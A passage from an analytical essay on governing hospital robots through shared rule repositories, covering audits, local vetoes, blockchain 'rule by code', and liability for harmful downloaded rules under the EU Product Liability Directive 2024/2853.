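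Auditing takes less time, but auditors can only catch problems in what they examine. EY's document review could not have revealed a command that switches off a bus. An auditor of a rule repository would need to collect the rules that robots in different hospitals received, compare them with the published rules, and check the list of exemptions.

Ruter is building something close to a local veto. The Yutong bus has only one connection to the outside, so Ruter can delay incoming signals and inspect an update before it reaches the bus. Inspection should be easier for rules than for bus software, since a nurse can read a sentence about cylinders. But the delay also holds back urgent corrections, and if each site decides for itself, their rules soon become inconsistent. If 40 hospitals each independently accept a correction with a probability of 95%, the chance that all 40 accept it is 0.95⁴⁰,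 or about 13%.

A hospital could reduce this problem by holding new permissions and exemptions until it approves them, while letting new bans take effect at once, subject to a later veto. An owner could still abuse a ban to stop the fleet, but only for a few hours.

Competition helps only if customers can afford to switch. Movia estimated that choosing European instead of Chinese buses in future tenders would cost 13 to 26 million Danish kroner more a year, EconoTimes reports. In August 2026, the Norwegian transport ministry proposed guidance for public buyers on security and a possible exemption from the zero-emission requirement, but no ban. The minister wants to avoid depending too much on one supplier or country, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). A robot maker could remove the choice altogether by building in its own repository.

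Different repositories can give robots incompatible rules. If one robot gives way to the left and another to the right, they may both stop at a junction or both go. A hospital that uses two repositories, or belongs to a federation, therefore needs one set of traffic rules for the building, even if the robots' other rules differ.

Blockchain storage offers less protection than it seems. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, distinguish the "rule of code", in which nobody is above the code, from "rule by code", in which a company governs its users through code that it can change. They argue that public blockchains operate under the rule of code. Nobody can alter a stored record alone, and changing the network's rules requires its users' agreement. Users who disagree can keep the old rules and split off into a separate network, called a fork.

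Even on a public blockchain, the owner of a contract like OpenMind's can publish a new rule set without anyone else's approval, so the robots' users are under rule by code.

Designers could replace the owner with a vote of all the users, but the faulty cylinder rule would then stay in force until enough of them had voted. A fork would be worse for robots than for a currency, because two halves of a fleet with different rules would still share the same corridors.

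For a hospital, the most worthwhile controls seem to be a local veto on permissions and an auditor who checks which rules the robots received, since neither delays an urgent ban. Shared keys are worth the delay for exemptions, which are rarely urgent and are the easiest rules to misuse without anyone noticing.

### Who pays when a downloaded rule hurts someone?

Suppose a repository publishes a rule that lets delivery robots push fallen gas cylinders out of the way. A robot follows it, a cylinder's valve breaks, and a patient is injured. In the European Union, the patient's claim would fall under the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) if the robot went on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to make their laws comply with the directive. Older robots generally remain under the 1985 directive.

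Under the new directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive counts software as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud, but its recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A rule compiled into a guard is clearly software. A rule written as an English sentence is harder to classify, because it reads like information but works like an instruction to the machine. The courts have yet to decide such a case.

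The patient may not need an answer, because the directive also covers related services. These are digital services that are connected to a product and that it needs to perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is continuous traffic data for a navigation system. If a robot stops whenever it can't reach the repository, the repository is very probably a related service. If the robot carries on with a local copy, lawyers could argue that the repository isn't a related service, so the choice of default behaviour may affect who is liable.

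The robot's manufacturer is liable for defects in related services or software within its control. This includes anything it supplies itself and anything it authorizes or consents to from someone else. A company that sells robots with a third party's repository built in is therefore liable for defects in that party's rules. If a defect comes from a later rule within its control, the company can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold. It can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that it was able to provide.

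According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a service merely by making a connection technically possible or by not prohibiting it. If a hospital connects its robots to a repository the manufacturer has never approved, the manufacturer has a good defence against claims over the downloaded rules.

The company that runs the repository can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, if the robot's maker had agreed to the connection. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two can divide the cost between them. If the repository's owner is outside the EU, the patient can claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

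The hospital normally faces claims under national law for its own negligence. But if it substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and puts it back into service, the directive treats it as a manufacturer. Adding a rule that lets a small delivery robot carry full cylinders might count as a substantial modification under both the directive and the Machinery Regulation.

A patient who has never seen the repository would find it difficult to prove their case. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. A repository that records which rule each robot used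 would help the patient in some cases and the company in others.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish rules for free would therefore usually be exempt, but a manufacturer that builds those rules into its robots would not be. The directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as the hospital's scanner.

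The directive compensates people for injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data, so most uses of the five powers fall outside it. If the owner shuts down a hospital's robots during a contract dispute and nobody is hurt, it gives the hospital no claim. What the hospital can recover then depends mainly on its contract, which the owner probably wrote.
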